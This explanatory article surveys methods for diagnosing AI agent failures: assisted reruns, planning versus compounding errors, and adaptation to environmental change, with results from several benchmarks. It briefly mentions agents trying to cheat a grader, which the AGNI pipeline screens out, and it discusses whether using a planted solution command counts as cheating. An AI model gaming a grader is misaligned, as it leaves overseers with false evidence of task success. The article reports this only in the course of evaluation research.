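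It is thus a strong assumption that the abilities are independent, and another that the task requires each only once. If the supplier fails on Monday and the courier goes on strike on Wednesday, the agent has to adapt twice, and the expected rate falls to 40.3%. The 50.4% is useful mainly as a reference point. Comparing an agent with it takes many runs, because even 100 joint runs give a standard error of about 5 points.

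### Rerunning the task with one piece of help

The easiest way to find out why an agent failed a joint task is to read the transcript. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) examined agents' performance on 150 workplace tasks at a simulated online shop and arranged the abilities they needed in a hierarchy, starting with tool use and planning, followed by adaptability, staying grounded in the facts, and common sense. But if a run fails at tool use, we can't tell whether the agent would otherwise have passed, because it might have made a planning error later.

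In an *assisted condition*, the benchmark reruns the task and supplies one thing the agent otherwise has to work out: the plan, the fact that something has changed, or the name of the right tool. The increase in the success rate is the *recovery*. If naming the tool raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 72%, trouble finding the tool caused many of its failures.

Hua and Lian made this kind of comparison when they gave agents the files an expert had selected. Apollo Research's tests include another, between easy versions and medium versions with fewer hints. In the easy version of the email task, agents learn that the filter exists and where to find its list of words. On the precursor tests, 75.9% of tasks had higher scores in the easy version and 8.3% had lower ones, so extra help usually raises scores, but not always.

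Recoveries don't normally add up to the total number of failures. The table continues the example of the 90%, 80% and 70% abilities, and assumes that they are independent and that each piece of help prevents every failure of its kind.

| Help supplied | Success rate | Recovery, in points | Shapley share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | | |
| The plan | 56.0% | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Notice of the change | 63.0% | 12.6 | 16.2 |
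| Name of the tool | 72.0% | 21.6 | 25.7 |
| All three | 100% | 49.6 | 49.6 |

The separate recoveries sum to 39.8 points, though the agent fails 49.6% of the time, because some runs go wrong in two ways and fixing one isn't enough. The plan recovers 5.6 points by itself but 10 points if the agent already has the other two pieces of help. A *Shapley value* averages the gain from each piece of help over every possible order of adding them, so that the shares sum to the total. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses this method to divide credit among an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. The method needs results for every combination of help, which is eight conditions for three kinds.

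One kind of help can also duplicate another or make a model perform worse. If a detailed plan already names the tool, supplying the tool's name separately adds nothing. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five general aids, such as planning instructions, tools and prompts to reflect. On questions that require combining several documents, adding prompts to reflect when the model already had tools lowered a small Llama model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a larger one's from 0.369 to 0.441. Planning instructions made the small model perform worse on average.

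Even so, the sum of the aids' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation between combinations on the small model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with one aid as with five. So the interactions may matter less for strong models, though Liu tested general instructions rather than correct plans for particular tasks.

A harder problem is that help often shortens the task. If the tester tells the agent that the first supplier has cancelled, the agent no longer has to notice the cancellation, but it also saves several steps and some of its budget. It might have passed without help if it had been given those extra steps. The tester can check this by rerunning the task with a larger budget and no help. The tester can also send a message of the same length about an irrelevant change, to see whether any news prompts the agent to recheck its work.

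The help may also cover only part of what its name suggests. An agent told about the cancellation could still reorder from the same supplier, so a small recovery doesn't prove that it had noticed the change on its own.

Testers have to rerun the successes as well as the failures. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, and the tester reruns only the failed tasks, adding a useless hint. The agent will pass about half of them, and the hint will look effective.

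### Combining the tests

A generator can produce matched instances for all three kinds of test. For example, seed 7 produces a bicycle-shop task, from which the program can also produce a planning question with the same prices, a Tuesday-morning test with the same cancelled order, a tool-discovery test with the same supplier, and reruns with each kind of help. A generator that computes a solution can print it as the plan, whereas in a realistic simulated company somebody would have to write a plan for every task.

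Matching the tasks across conditions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose help raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. If each condition uses a different set of 200 tasks, the difference has a standard error of 4.9 points, so it could still be chance. If both conditions use the same 200 tasks, and help turns 15% of them from failures into successes and 5% from successes into failures, the standard error falls to 3.1 points.

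The costs below are for running one agent on 200 instances. They assume that each short test costs one cent and that each longer run has the average price and duration from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*.

| Part of the evaluation | What it contributes | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single-skill tests | Whether each ability works when the test asks for it | 600 | $6 |
| Joint task | Whether the agent can do the whole job | 200 | $2,160 |
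| Three assisted conditions | How much each kind of help recovers | 600 | $6,480 |
| The four remaining combinations of help | Whether the recoveries overlap | 800 | $8,640 |

The joint runs alone take nearly 300 hours, though a tester can run many at once. Short multi-step tests would cost more than a cent, but still only a tiny part of the total. For most purposes the last row isn't worth paying for, except when two kinds of help each recover little on their own, because the agent may need both.

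Combining the tests also supports conclusions that no single test can. If an agent passes the tool-discovery test, fails the joint task, and then passes it when given the name of the tool, it can probably find tools but doesn't realise when it needs one, so training it on more tool searches would be the wrong response. If an agent fails the joint task even with all three kinds of help, the cause is something the single-skill tests left out, such as keeping track of what it has already done.

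The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already uses part of this design. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a separate category of autonomy tests for precursors, which it describes as skills upstream of hazardous capabilities. Evaluators with less money can reduce the number of joint runs. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses records of earlier agents' runs to choose a small set of tasks, tests a new agent on those, and estimates its score on the full benchmark. On four software benchmarks, it recovered scores and rankings better than earlier methods did. Such estimates are likely to be least reliable for agents that fail in ways earlier agents didn't, and developers most need the assisted reruns for those agents.

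## Whether long tasks fail through bad plans or accumulated errors

An agent running the bicycle shop for a month can fail because of a bad plan, such as spending the whole budget on brake pads in the first week. It can also fail with a sensible plan, because a month contains hundreds of steps and one mistyped quantity may be enough to ruin the result. An agent that plans badly needs to reason better about consequences, while one whose slips accumulate needs to make fewer errors and check its work more.

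*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes long-horizon failures to bad plans, in which short-sighted early choices have effects that grow. It finds these failures even in environments where nothing is random. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue instead that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning.

### The compounding model

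If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and a single error makes the whole task fail, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps at which success falls to a given rate $s$ is

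$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If an agent must get every step right and its errors are independent, 99% accuracy per step gives it a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a test of single steps, therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

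*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the idea to METR's time horizons by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizons. Ord has since concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

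*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether long tasks fail through bad plans or accumulated errors. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 98%, and these rates stay constant throughout each task. The agent completes 52% of 100-step tasks and 42% of 200-step tasks. These results suggest that it loses 48% of its runs in the first hundred steps and only 19% of the rest in the second hundred. The failure rate falls because most of the runs that survive the first hundred steps are on easy tasks, not because the agent becomes more careful.

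A better test scores the same opening steps in a short and a long version of a task. Zhao did this in four experiments on two open reasoning models, and in each one, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the shared steps. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. An error rate measured on a short task may therefore underestimate the rate on a long one.

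### Recovery and correlated errors

The formula also assumes that agents never fix their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success becomes

$$\left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. Repairing half its errors raises that to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. METR read 63 failed runs by two models and found that the newer one adapted to its mistakes much better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

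The harness can also correct errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves. The system treated each move as a separate task and sampled answers until one led the vote by a set margin. Without correction, an agent would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake. However, voting helps only if the attempts make different mistakes, and it has to happen before the agent acts. As *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out, reconsidering a decision doesn't reverse what the agent has already changed. The system in that paper rewinds the environment to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator, but an order placed with a parts supplier usually can't be undone this way.

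Errors also tend to cluster. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the average error rate is 1.05% per step. The simple model therefore predicts 35% success over 100 steps, but the true figure is 52% because the errors fall mostly on tasks that would have failed anyway. Errors can also cluster within a run if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving each model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied the plan by naming a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

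All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, whereas under the compounding model it would stay constant.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers and varied the share that were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the history contained more errors, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. This affected larger models too, but not Qwen3's thinking models, which reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Dropping old turns from the history also helped, while asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

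The team then asked for many additions in a single turn and measured the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. In September 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the compounding model, these lengths imply about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini, a difference that would not show up in a short test.

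This is good evidence that execution can fail on its own, but weaker evidence that execution explains most failures of current agents. Thinking removed the self-conditioning, and adding numbers involves few of the choices that real work does. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. But they counted some runs in which earlier errors had led to an illogical plan, and those runs could support either explanation.

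### Tasks with an expert's plan

Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, tested agents on 1,150 office tasks in eight areas, including customer service, IT and human resources. The environment has 164 database tables and 512 tools, and they gave the agents the tools each task needed. Database queries check whether the agent met the goal, kept the records consistent and followed company policy, and a task counts only if every check passes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of the 14 models, at 37.4%.

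An expert also wrote a step-by-step plan for each task. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rates in the three hardest single areas under four conditions.

| Condition | Customer service | IT service | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| A plan the model wrote first | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| The model's plan, divided among subagents | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
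| The expert's plan | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

The summary of *EnterpriseOps-Gym* for the machine-learning conference ICML says performance nearly doubled with expert plans. That is accurate for IT service, but success more than doubled in human resources and more than tripled in customer service. Smaller models gained 14 to 35 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, rose from 3.8% to 37.2% in customer service.

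The effect of task length is also evidence against accumulated errors as the main cause here. An expert needs only nine steps on average, so Opus 4.5's 37.4% success rate corresponds to about 90% success per step, which is too low to call "nearly reliable". The average success rate of the closed models fell from about 35% on four-step tasks to just under 20% on sixteen-step tasks. If every step carried the same independent risk, a model that completes 35% of four-step tasks would complete only 1.5% of sixteen-step ones. Length matters, but most of the failures come from something already present in short tasks.

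The experts' plans may make up for more than weak planning. In one task, the agent had to attach a help article to a support case and email the customer. It gave the article the wrong label under company policy and never worked out that it could trace the customer's address through other records. The experts' plans list the steps and cite the relevant policies, so they also help an agent that can order its actions but misreads the rules. Even with an expert's plan, Sonnet 4.5 failed at least four tasks in ten in every area, and a bad plan can't explain those failures.

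Newer models do better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reran the benchmark with its own harness, and its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 completed 51% of tasks. In early December, the firm's *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page still ranked that model first, with 51.1%, just ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4%. Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks. Tasks have 5.3 checks on average, so if errors were independent, it would complete roughly 29% of tasks rather than 51%. Part of the gap arises because some tasks have only one or two checks, but much of it is probably due to errors clustering in the same tasks.

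The experiment with expert plans covers only models from 2025. *Embo-Harness* (2026), which used GPT-6-generation models to control robots, offers one hint about newer models. Adding a separate planning call took longer and gave no improvement. These models may plan as well while acting as they do when asked for a plan, though a human expert might still plan better.

### Writing the whole plan in advance

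Leading models can now write very long plans for fully specified problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition and checked every answer with VAL, a program that tests whether a plan is valid. In the updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 only 20 and GPT-3.5 none. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks.

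These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't plan. They are also relevant to execution, because writing a valid 200-step plan requires keeping track of how each action changes the situation.

*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov et al., 2025) sets a messier problem in a role-playing game. The model must work out which equipment will defeat a monster, gather the materials, craft the items and fight. It writes the entire plan as Python code, which a simulator then runs. The easiest level takes about 40 actions on average and the hardest about 937, with some plans exceeding a thousand. The hardest level also requires the character to acquire skills first and adds attractive items that are impossible to craft.

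The builders' analysis separates choosing the wrong equipment from errors in carrying out the plan, such as gathering too little ore. The table's last three columns show shares of all base tasks. The remaining failures include invalid code.

| Model (2025) | Success, base tasks | Success, hardest level | Wrong equipment only | Execution errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 65% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
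| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 20% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 5% | 22.2% | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 44.4% | 0% | 24.4% | 3.9% | 21.7% |

Equipment was the more common problem for all four models, which supports the view that long tasks fail because of bad plans. The weakest models usually made both kinds of error at once, so their failures don't clearly favor either explanation.

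HeroBench's "thousands of actions" can mislead, though, because one line of code can repeat an action many times, and even the hardest tasks have only about 41 distinct milestones. Choosing equipment is mostly a calculation about damage and resistance, made once at the start, so it tests foresight less than the word "planning" suggests. Because the model never sees the results of its actions, a miscounted ingredient ruins a run that an agent that sees those results could have saved by going back for more.

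### Hidden rules and failure labels

An agent can't write a full plan if it doesn't yet know how its environment works. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in three such environments: a grid whose letters have unknown effects, a machine that transforms sequences of letters, and a laboratory for breeding alien organisms. The agent experiments and then reports the rules. Runs average more than 60 tool calls in the standard version and more than 400 in the heaviest. Human participants outscored all five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

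The researchers varied the number of hidden rules in the grid to test whether length caused the failures. GLM-4.5 earned 34.4% of the available points with one rule, 14.1% with two and 5.62% with five. The researchers conclude that the long horizon could be the dominant bottleneck. But each rule is worth 20 points, so the maximum score grows with the number of rules. GLM-4.5 earned 6.9 points with one rule and 5.6 points with two, three, four or five, so it discovered about the same amount however many rules there were. Compounding errors wouldn't produce that pattern, but an agent that settles for a partial answer might. GLM-4.5 also struggled to find even a single rule, as its 34.4% score shows.

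Luo and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this better, which they call *in-context locking*. Agents become attached to early assumptions and keep exploring in the same narrow way. Extra steps didn't reliably help. On the grid, GLM-4.5 scored 7.30 with 125 steps and 6.56 with 150. It did better when the harness cleared the conversation once it was full and had the agent continue from its own notes. Locking involves both bad planning and accumulated errors, since the first guess is a bad decision and the later steps compound it. These scores are from 2025, and later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that agents have since become much better at discovering rules.

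*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and robots, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. The study collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. If every step had the same chance of failure, the largest drops would come at the start. The later drop therefore suggests that individual steps become less reliable in longer tasks, unless each extension added more steps than the last.

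The researchers blame planning errors and forgotten instructions, and don't expect better base models alone to solve the problem. They class 72.5% of failures as "process-level" and 27.5% as "design-level", but these figures don't settle the dispute because the process-level group includes both planning errors and accumulated errors, along with misread instructions and unnoticed changes in the environment. One run can also have several labels. In one of their examples, an agent drops a database backup before it has finished transferring the data. This was a planning error, but it did no harm until the transfer failed.

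This ambiguity remains even when labelling is reliable. On 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed with one human's at a kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), while two human experts agreed at 0.61. But each label is a judgment about why a run failed, and only an assisted rerun can test that judgment.

### How a benchmark can separate the causes

Four additions to an ordinary benchmark would help to distinguish the two explanations.

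| Addition | Result expected from bad plans | Result expected from accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Check the plan before the agent acts | Most failed runs began with an invalid plan | Most failed runs began with a valid plan |
| Record each subgoal | Runs fail repeatedly at the same decision | Runs fail at scattered points |
| Supply a correct plan | Success rises, even on short tasks | Success changes little and still falls with length |
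| Plant one error partway through | The agent notices but chooses a poor remedy | The agent doesn't notice and builds on the error |

Checking a plan requires a program such as VAL or the solver in a task generator. The benchmark must also record whether the agent follows its plan. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's one-contract rule in YC-Bench might have passed such a check, but the agent broke the rule a turn later.

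Subgoal records show how far a run got. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports on 1,503 simulated robot tasks, where several models made substantial progress on episodes of more than ten subtasks but seldom completed them. Accumulated errors would produce this pattern, but so would a plan that is sound until its last stage. *LEAD* (2026) gets more detail from puzzles by having the model write both its move and the resulting position, so a grader can tell a badly chosen move from a good move that the model applied incorrectly.

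Supplying the agent with a plan works best as a test when the tasks vary in length. With AgentCE-Bench, for example, a tester could provide the solution and see whether success still falls as the number of hidden slots rises. The tester should also try giving the agent a plan it wrote itself, in the same format, because any written plan may help it keep track of its work. If several plans would succeed, the grader must allow the agent to depart from the supplied one.

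A tester can measure recovery by starting one run halfway through a task with one mistake already made, such as an order for twelve brake pads instead of twenty, and another run from the same point with the correct order. The difference in success measures the mistake's effect, and the share of mistakes the agent repairs estimates $r$ in the recovery formula. PlanBench-XL's blocked routes also force an agent to replan, though there is no error to repair.

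The position of the planted error also matters. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* reports that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from early errors, whereas agents that compared where different sequences of steps would lead recovered wherever the first error occurred. The tester should therefore plant some errors early and others late, and include both mistakes the agent can undo and ones it can only compensate for. The results will probably overstate somewhat how well agents recover, because an agent may spot a planted mistake more easily than one that follows from its own misunderstanding of the task.

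## Whether agents adapt when the environment changes

An agent that repairs its own mistakes can still fail when its environment changes. In the bicycle shop, the supplier cancels the order overnight, so the previous day's sensible plan no longer works. A test whose set-up never varies can't show whether an agent would cope with such a change. An agent that does well on the test might cope, because solving a hard task already involves reading error messages and trying another approach, or it might have succeeded only because its habits suit the usual set-up.

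### What changes, when, and with what warning

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) sort changes into four kinds in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. The last column gives examples from their work on agents that use a computer terminal.

| What changes | In the bicycle shop | In a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The catalogue starts listing prices per pair of pads | Log files use a different text encoding, so a search for "ERROR" finds nothing |
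| Available actions | A supplier closes its ordering page and takes orders by email | A command for starting background programs refuses to run |
| Permissions | Orders over 100 dollars now need the owner's approval | The folder for results becomes read-only |
| Dynamics | Unpaid orders now expire after an hour | The archive command adds a folder name to every file it packs |

Some changes affect only appearances. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) renames a tool's parameters or adds similar tools without changing what the original tool does. In half the games in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the characters, objects or layouts change between episodes while the hidden rules stay fixed, so the agent should keep what it has learned. When the rules change, the agent has to discard some of that knowledge.

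The timing of a change determines where the agent's outdated belief came from. If the change comes before the episode, the belief comes from training. If it comes between episodes, the agent's own notes may be out of date. If it comes in the middle of a run, it contradicts what the agent has just observed. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a grid game with mid-run changes. Conditions in the world shift every 25 steps, and the agent's own abilities change every 100 steps. For example, its moves may start to fail more often.

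An agent may learn of a change from its instructions, a notice in the environment, an error message, or only from results that look wrong. The last case seems the hardest. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites work finding that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentPerturb* that giving a tool a false description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs and produces no error.

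### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Many changes to an environment don't affect a given agent. For example, blocking a command the agent never uses doesn't test whether it can adapt. Singh and colleagues therefore start from successful runs. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), finds an assumption that a run depended on and changes the environment to make it false.

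In one task, the agent must start a server that tracks machine-learning experiments, then train a small model and register it there. In successful runs, agents started the server with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running in the background. The instructions included no guarantee that `nohup` would work. AGNI wraps `nohup` in a script that stops it from launching the server, but an agent can still start the server directly.

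To build such a pair of tasks, AGNI has GPT-5.5 attempt the original task eight times, and drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then reads the runs and lists the assumptions behind them. For each relevant kind of change, it proposes five alterations that would break an assumption. It builds the more promising ones and writes a new reference solution for each. The instructions and the success criterion stay the same, and the agent is not told about the change.

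AGNI keeps a pair only if the new solution passes and the original one fails. GPT-5.5 must also pass the changed task at least once in eight fresh attempts. A final review checks that the model dealt with the change in every successful attempt and did not try to cheat the grader in any attempt. The evaluation uses 345 pairs, 140 of them from a collection called Endless Terminals.

Singh and colleagues run each agent on the original task, on the changed task, and on the changed task with a description of the change added to the instructions. If $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{novel}}$ and $P_{\text{disc}}$ are the three success rates, then

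$$\text{adaptation gap} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \text{disclosure gain} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}},$$

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{disclosure gain}}{\text{adaptation gap}}.$$

On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 passes 97.0% of the original tasks and 74.5% of the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 22.5 points. Disclosing the changes recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap across the seven models tested. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would reach roughly 91%, about 6 points below its original score.

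The table shows all seven models on Endless Terminals, with gaps calculated before rounding. The last column is the changed-task score divided by the original score.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap, in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
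| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

Success on fixed tasks partly predicts success on changed ones. The same four models score highest on both, and the rank correlation is 0.79. Within this leading group, it predicts much less. For example, GPT-5.4-mini beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but trails it by 12 on the changed ones. These models are several releases behind the current leaders, so the scores themselves are probably out of date.

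Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They removed information from the agent's inputs, added irrelevant material or inserted errors. Relative to its original level, success fell by 21.8% on a set of professional tasks and 26.4% on a set of software tasks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unaltered professional tasks, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much. More capable models tended to lose less, though the trend was not statistically significant.

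Some of the differences between models in how far their scores drop may be due to chance, because each original score comes from only 25 tasks, while each altered score comes from 300 episodes. A model that was lucky on the original tasks will appear to lose more. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score and the largest drop, and Kimi K3 had the lowest original score and the smallest drop.

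### From noticing a change to acting on it

Weaker models often notice that the environment has changed. In Singh and colleagues' analysis, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a way past it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Grok also repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

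Even strong models sometimes notice a suspicious result without finding its cause. In the task with the changed text encoding, the agent had to count errors and warnings in logs. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that its counts of zero looked suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported the zeros anyway. In another run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the file's raw bytes, recognised the encoding and got the counts right.

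In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts in one environment, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. They may be right, but an agent could also reasonably regard using such a command as cheating. AGNI's tasks avoid this ambiguity because the agent has no reason to ignore a broken command.

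More reasoning helps some models. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its gap narrowed from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap shrank by only 4 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort and lost about 4 points at high effort.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways, including GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print.

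| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap, in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, with the model labelling each action's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

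Training with GRPO on ordinary tasks made the model much better at those tasks but didn't increase the share of success it kept after a change. ECHO nearly doubled that share using the same tasks, so a model can learn some adaptability from fixed tasks with a suitable training method. Training on changed tasks increased it further. The adaptation gap is misleading on its own. In the fourth row, the gap is about as large as before training, even though success on changed tasks quadrupled.

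The model may partly have learned what AGNI's changes look like. Singh and colleagues kept the training and test tasks separate but used the same pipeline to change both. On TB-Lite, a different set of terminal tasks, training on changed tasks raised the success rate after a change by only 2.3 percentage points, from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### A hidden rule that drifts

AGNI makes its changes before the run begins, so the agent never sees the original environment. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn a rule and then changes the rule without notice. In one episode, the agent plays a production supervisor who decides for each work order whether to leave the schedule alone, reorder the work, authorise overtime or move the job to another line. Eight numbers describe each order, and three of them determine the best choice.

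The hidden rule belongs to one of four families. An *additive* rule takes a weighted sum of the three factors. A *conjunctive* rule requires every condition to hold, so the weakest factor determines the result. A *disjunctive* rule requires only one condition to hold, so the strongest factor determines the result. A *lexicographic* rule checks the factors in a fixed order and stops at the first decisive one. The agent knows these definitions but not which family applies or which factors matter.

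Each episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may *probe*, which means inventing up to 16 cases and seeing how well every action would do in each. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one factor is replaced by another and a third reverses direction, so that a high value that called for stronger action now calls for weaker action. The agent can discover these changes only from its falling rewards or new probes. The harness removes completed cases from the agent's history but keeps the rewards and probes.

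The main score, *calibrated accuracy*, gives partial credit for near-optimal actions and subtracts what random choice would earn:

$$\text{CA} = \frac{\bar p - \bar b}{1 - \bar b}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the agent's average credit and $\bar b$ is the average credit for choosing at random, where the worst action in each case earns 0 and the best earns 1. If the agent averages 0.79 and random choice averages 0.40, calibrated accuracy is 65%.

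Gemini 3.8 Flash came first of eight models with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9%. Wang and colleagues also asked each agent, before and after the drift, which factors mattered and in which direction. They scored the changes it identified with F1, which penalises both missed changes and false ones. Gemini scored 63.7%, GPT-6 Sol 47.6% and GPT-6 Luna 10.0%. Across all models, agents described the rule identically before and after the drift in 36% of episodes.

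Among the six models that had learned something before the drift, calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, these models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level, though they'd had about as long to learn the new rule as the old one.

Reversals were especially hard to recognise. In the production episode, GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in the trend of the line's output. The rewards showed that stronger action was now better when the trend was rising, but the agent kept following the opposite rule. For an order with a steeply falling trend, it chose the most drastic action and earned one of the worst rewards available.

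Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark without the drift, which raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 6.2 points across six models. In another rerun, they kept the drift but left completed cases in the agent's history, so that evidence built up without probing. This raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 9.4 points across the same six models. Including Qwen3.5-9B, a seventh model they tested, changes the averages to 5.3 and 10.3 points.

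The averages conceal large differences between models. Removing the drift raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14.7 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.6. Without drift, GPT-6 Sol made 57 distinct probes per episode instead of 99, so it may have settled for a rougher version of the rule. Supplying evidence helped every model except Qwen3.8-27B, which lost 3.9 points. That model probed much less once it had the old cases to rely on, and some of those cases became misleading after the drift.

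Requiring agents to make a minimum number of probes before every batch left average accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Wang and colleagues infer that agents choose uninformative probes, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how informative the probes were.

### Changing data, tools and schemas together

A business system is harder to alter than a hidden rule because its parts depend on one another. Suppose a benchmark builder gives the bicycle-shop agent a new tool for cancelling orders but forgets to add a "cancelled" status to the database. The agent cancels an order, the database still lists it as active, and the grader marks the agent wrong because of a fault in the test.

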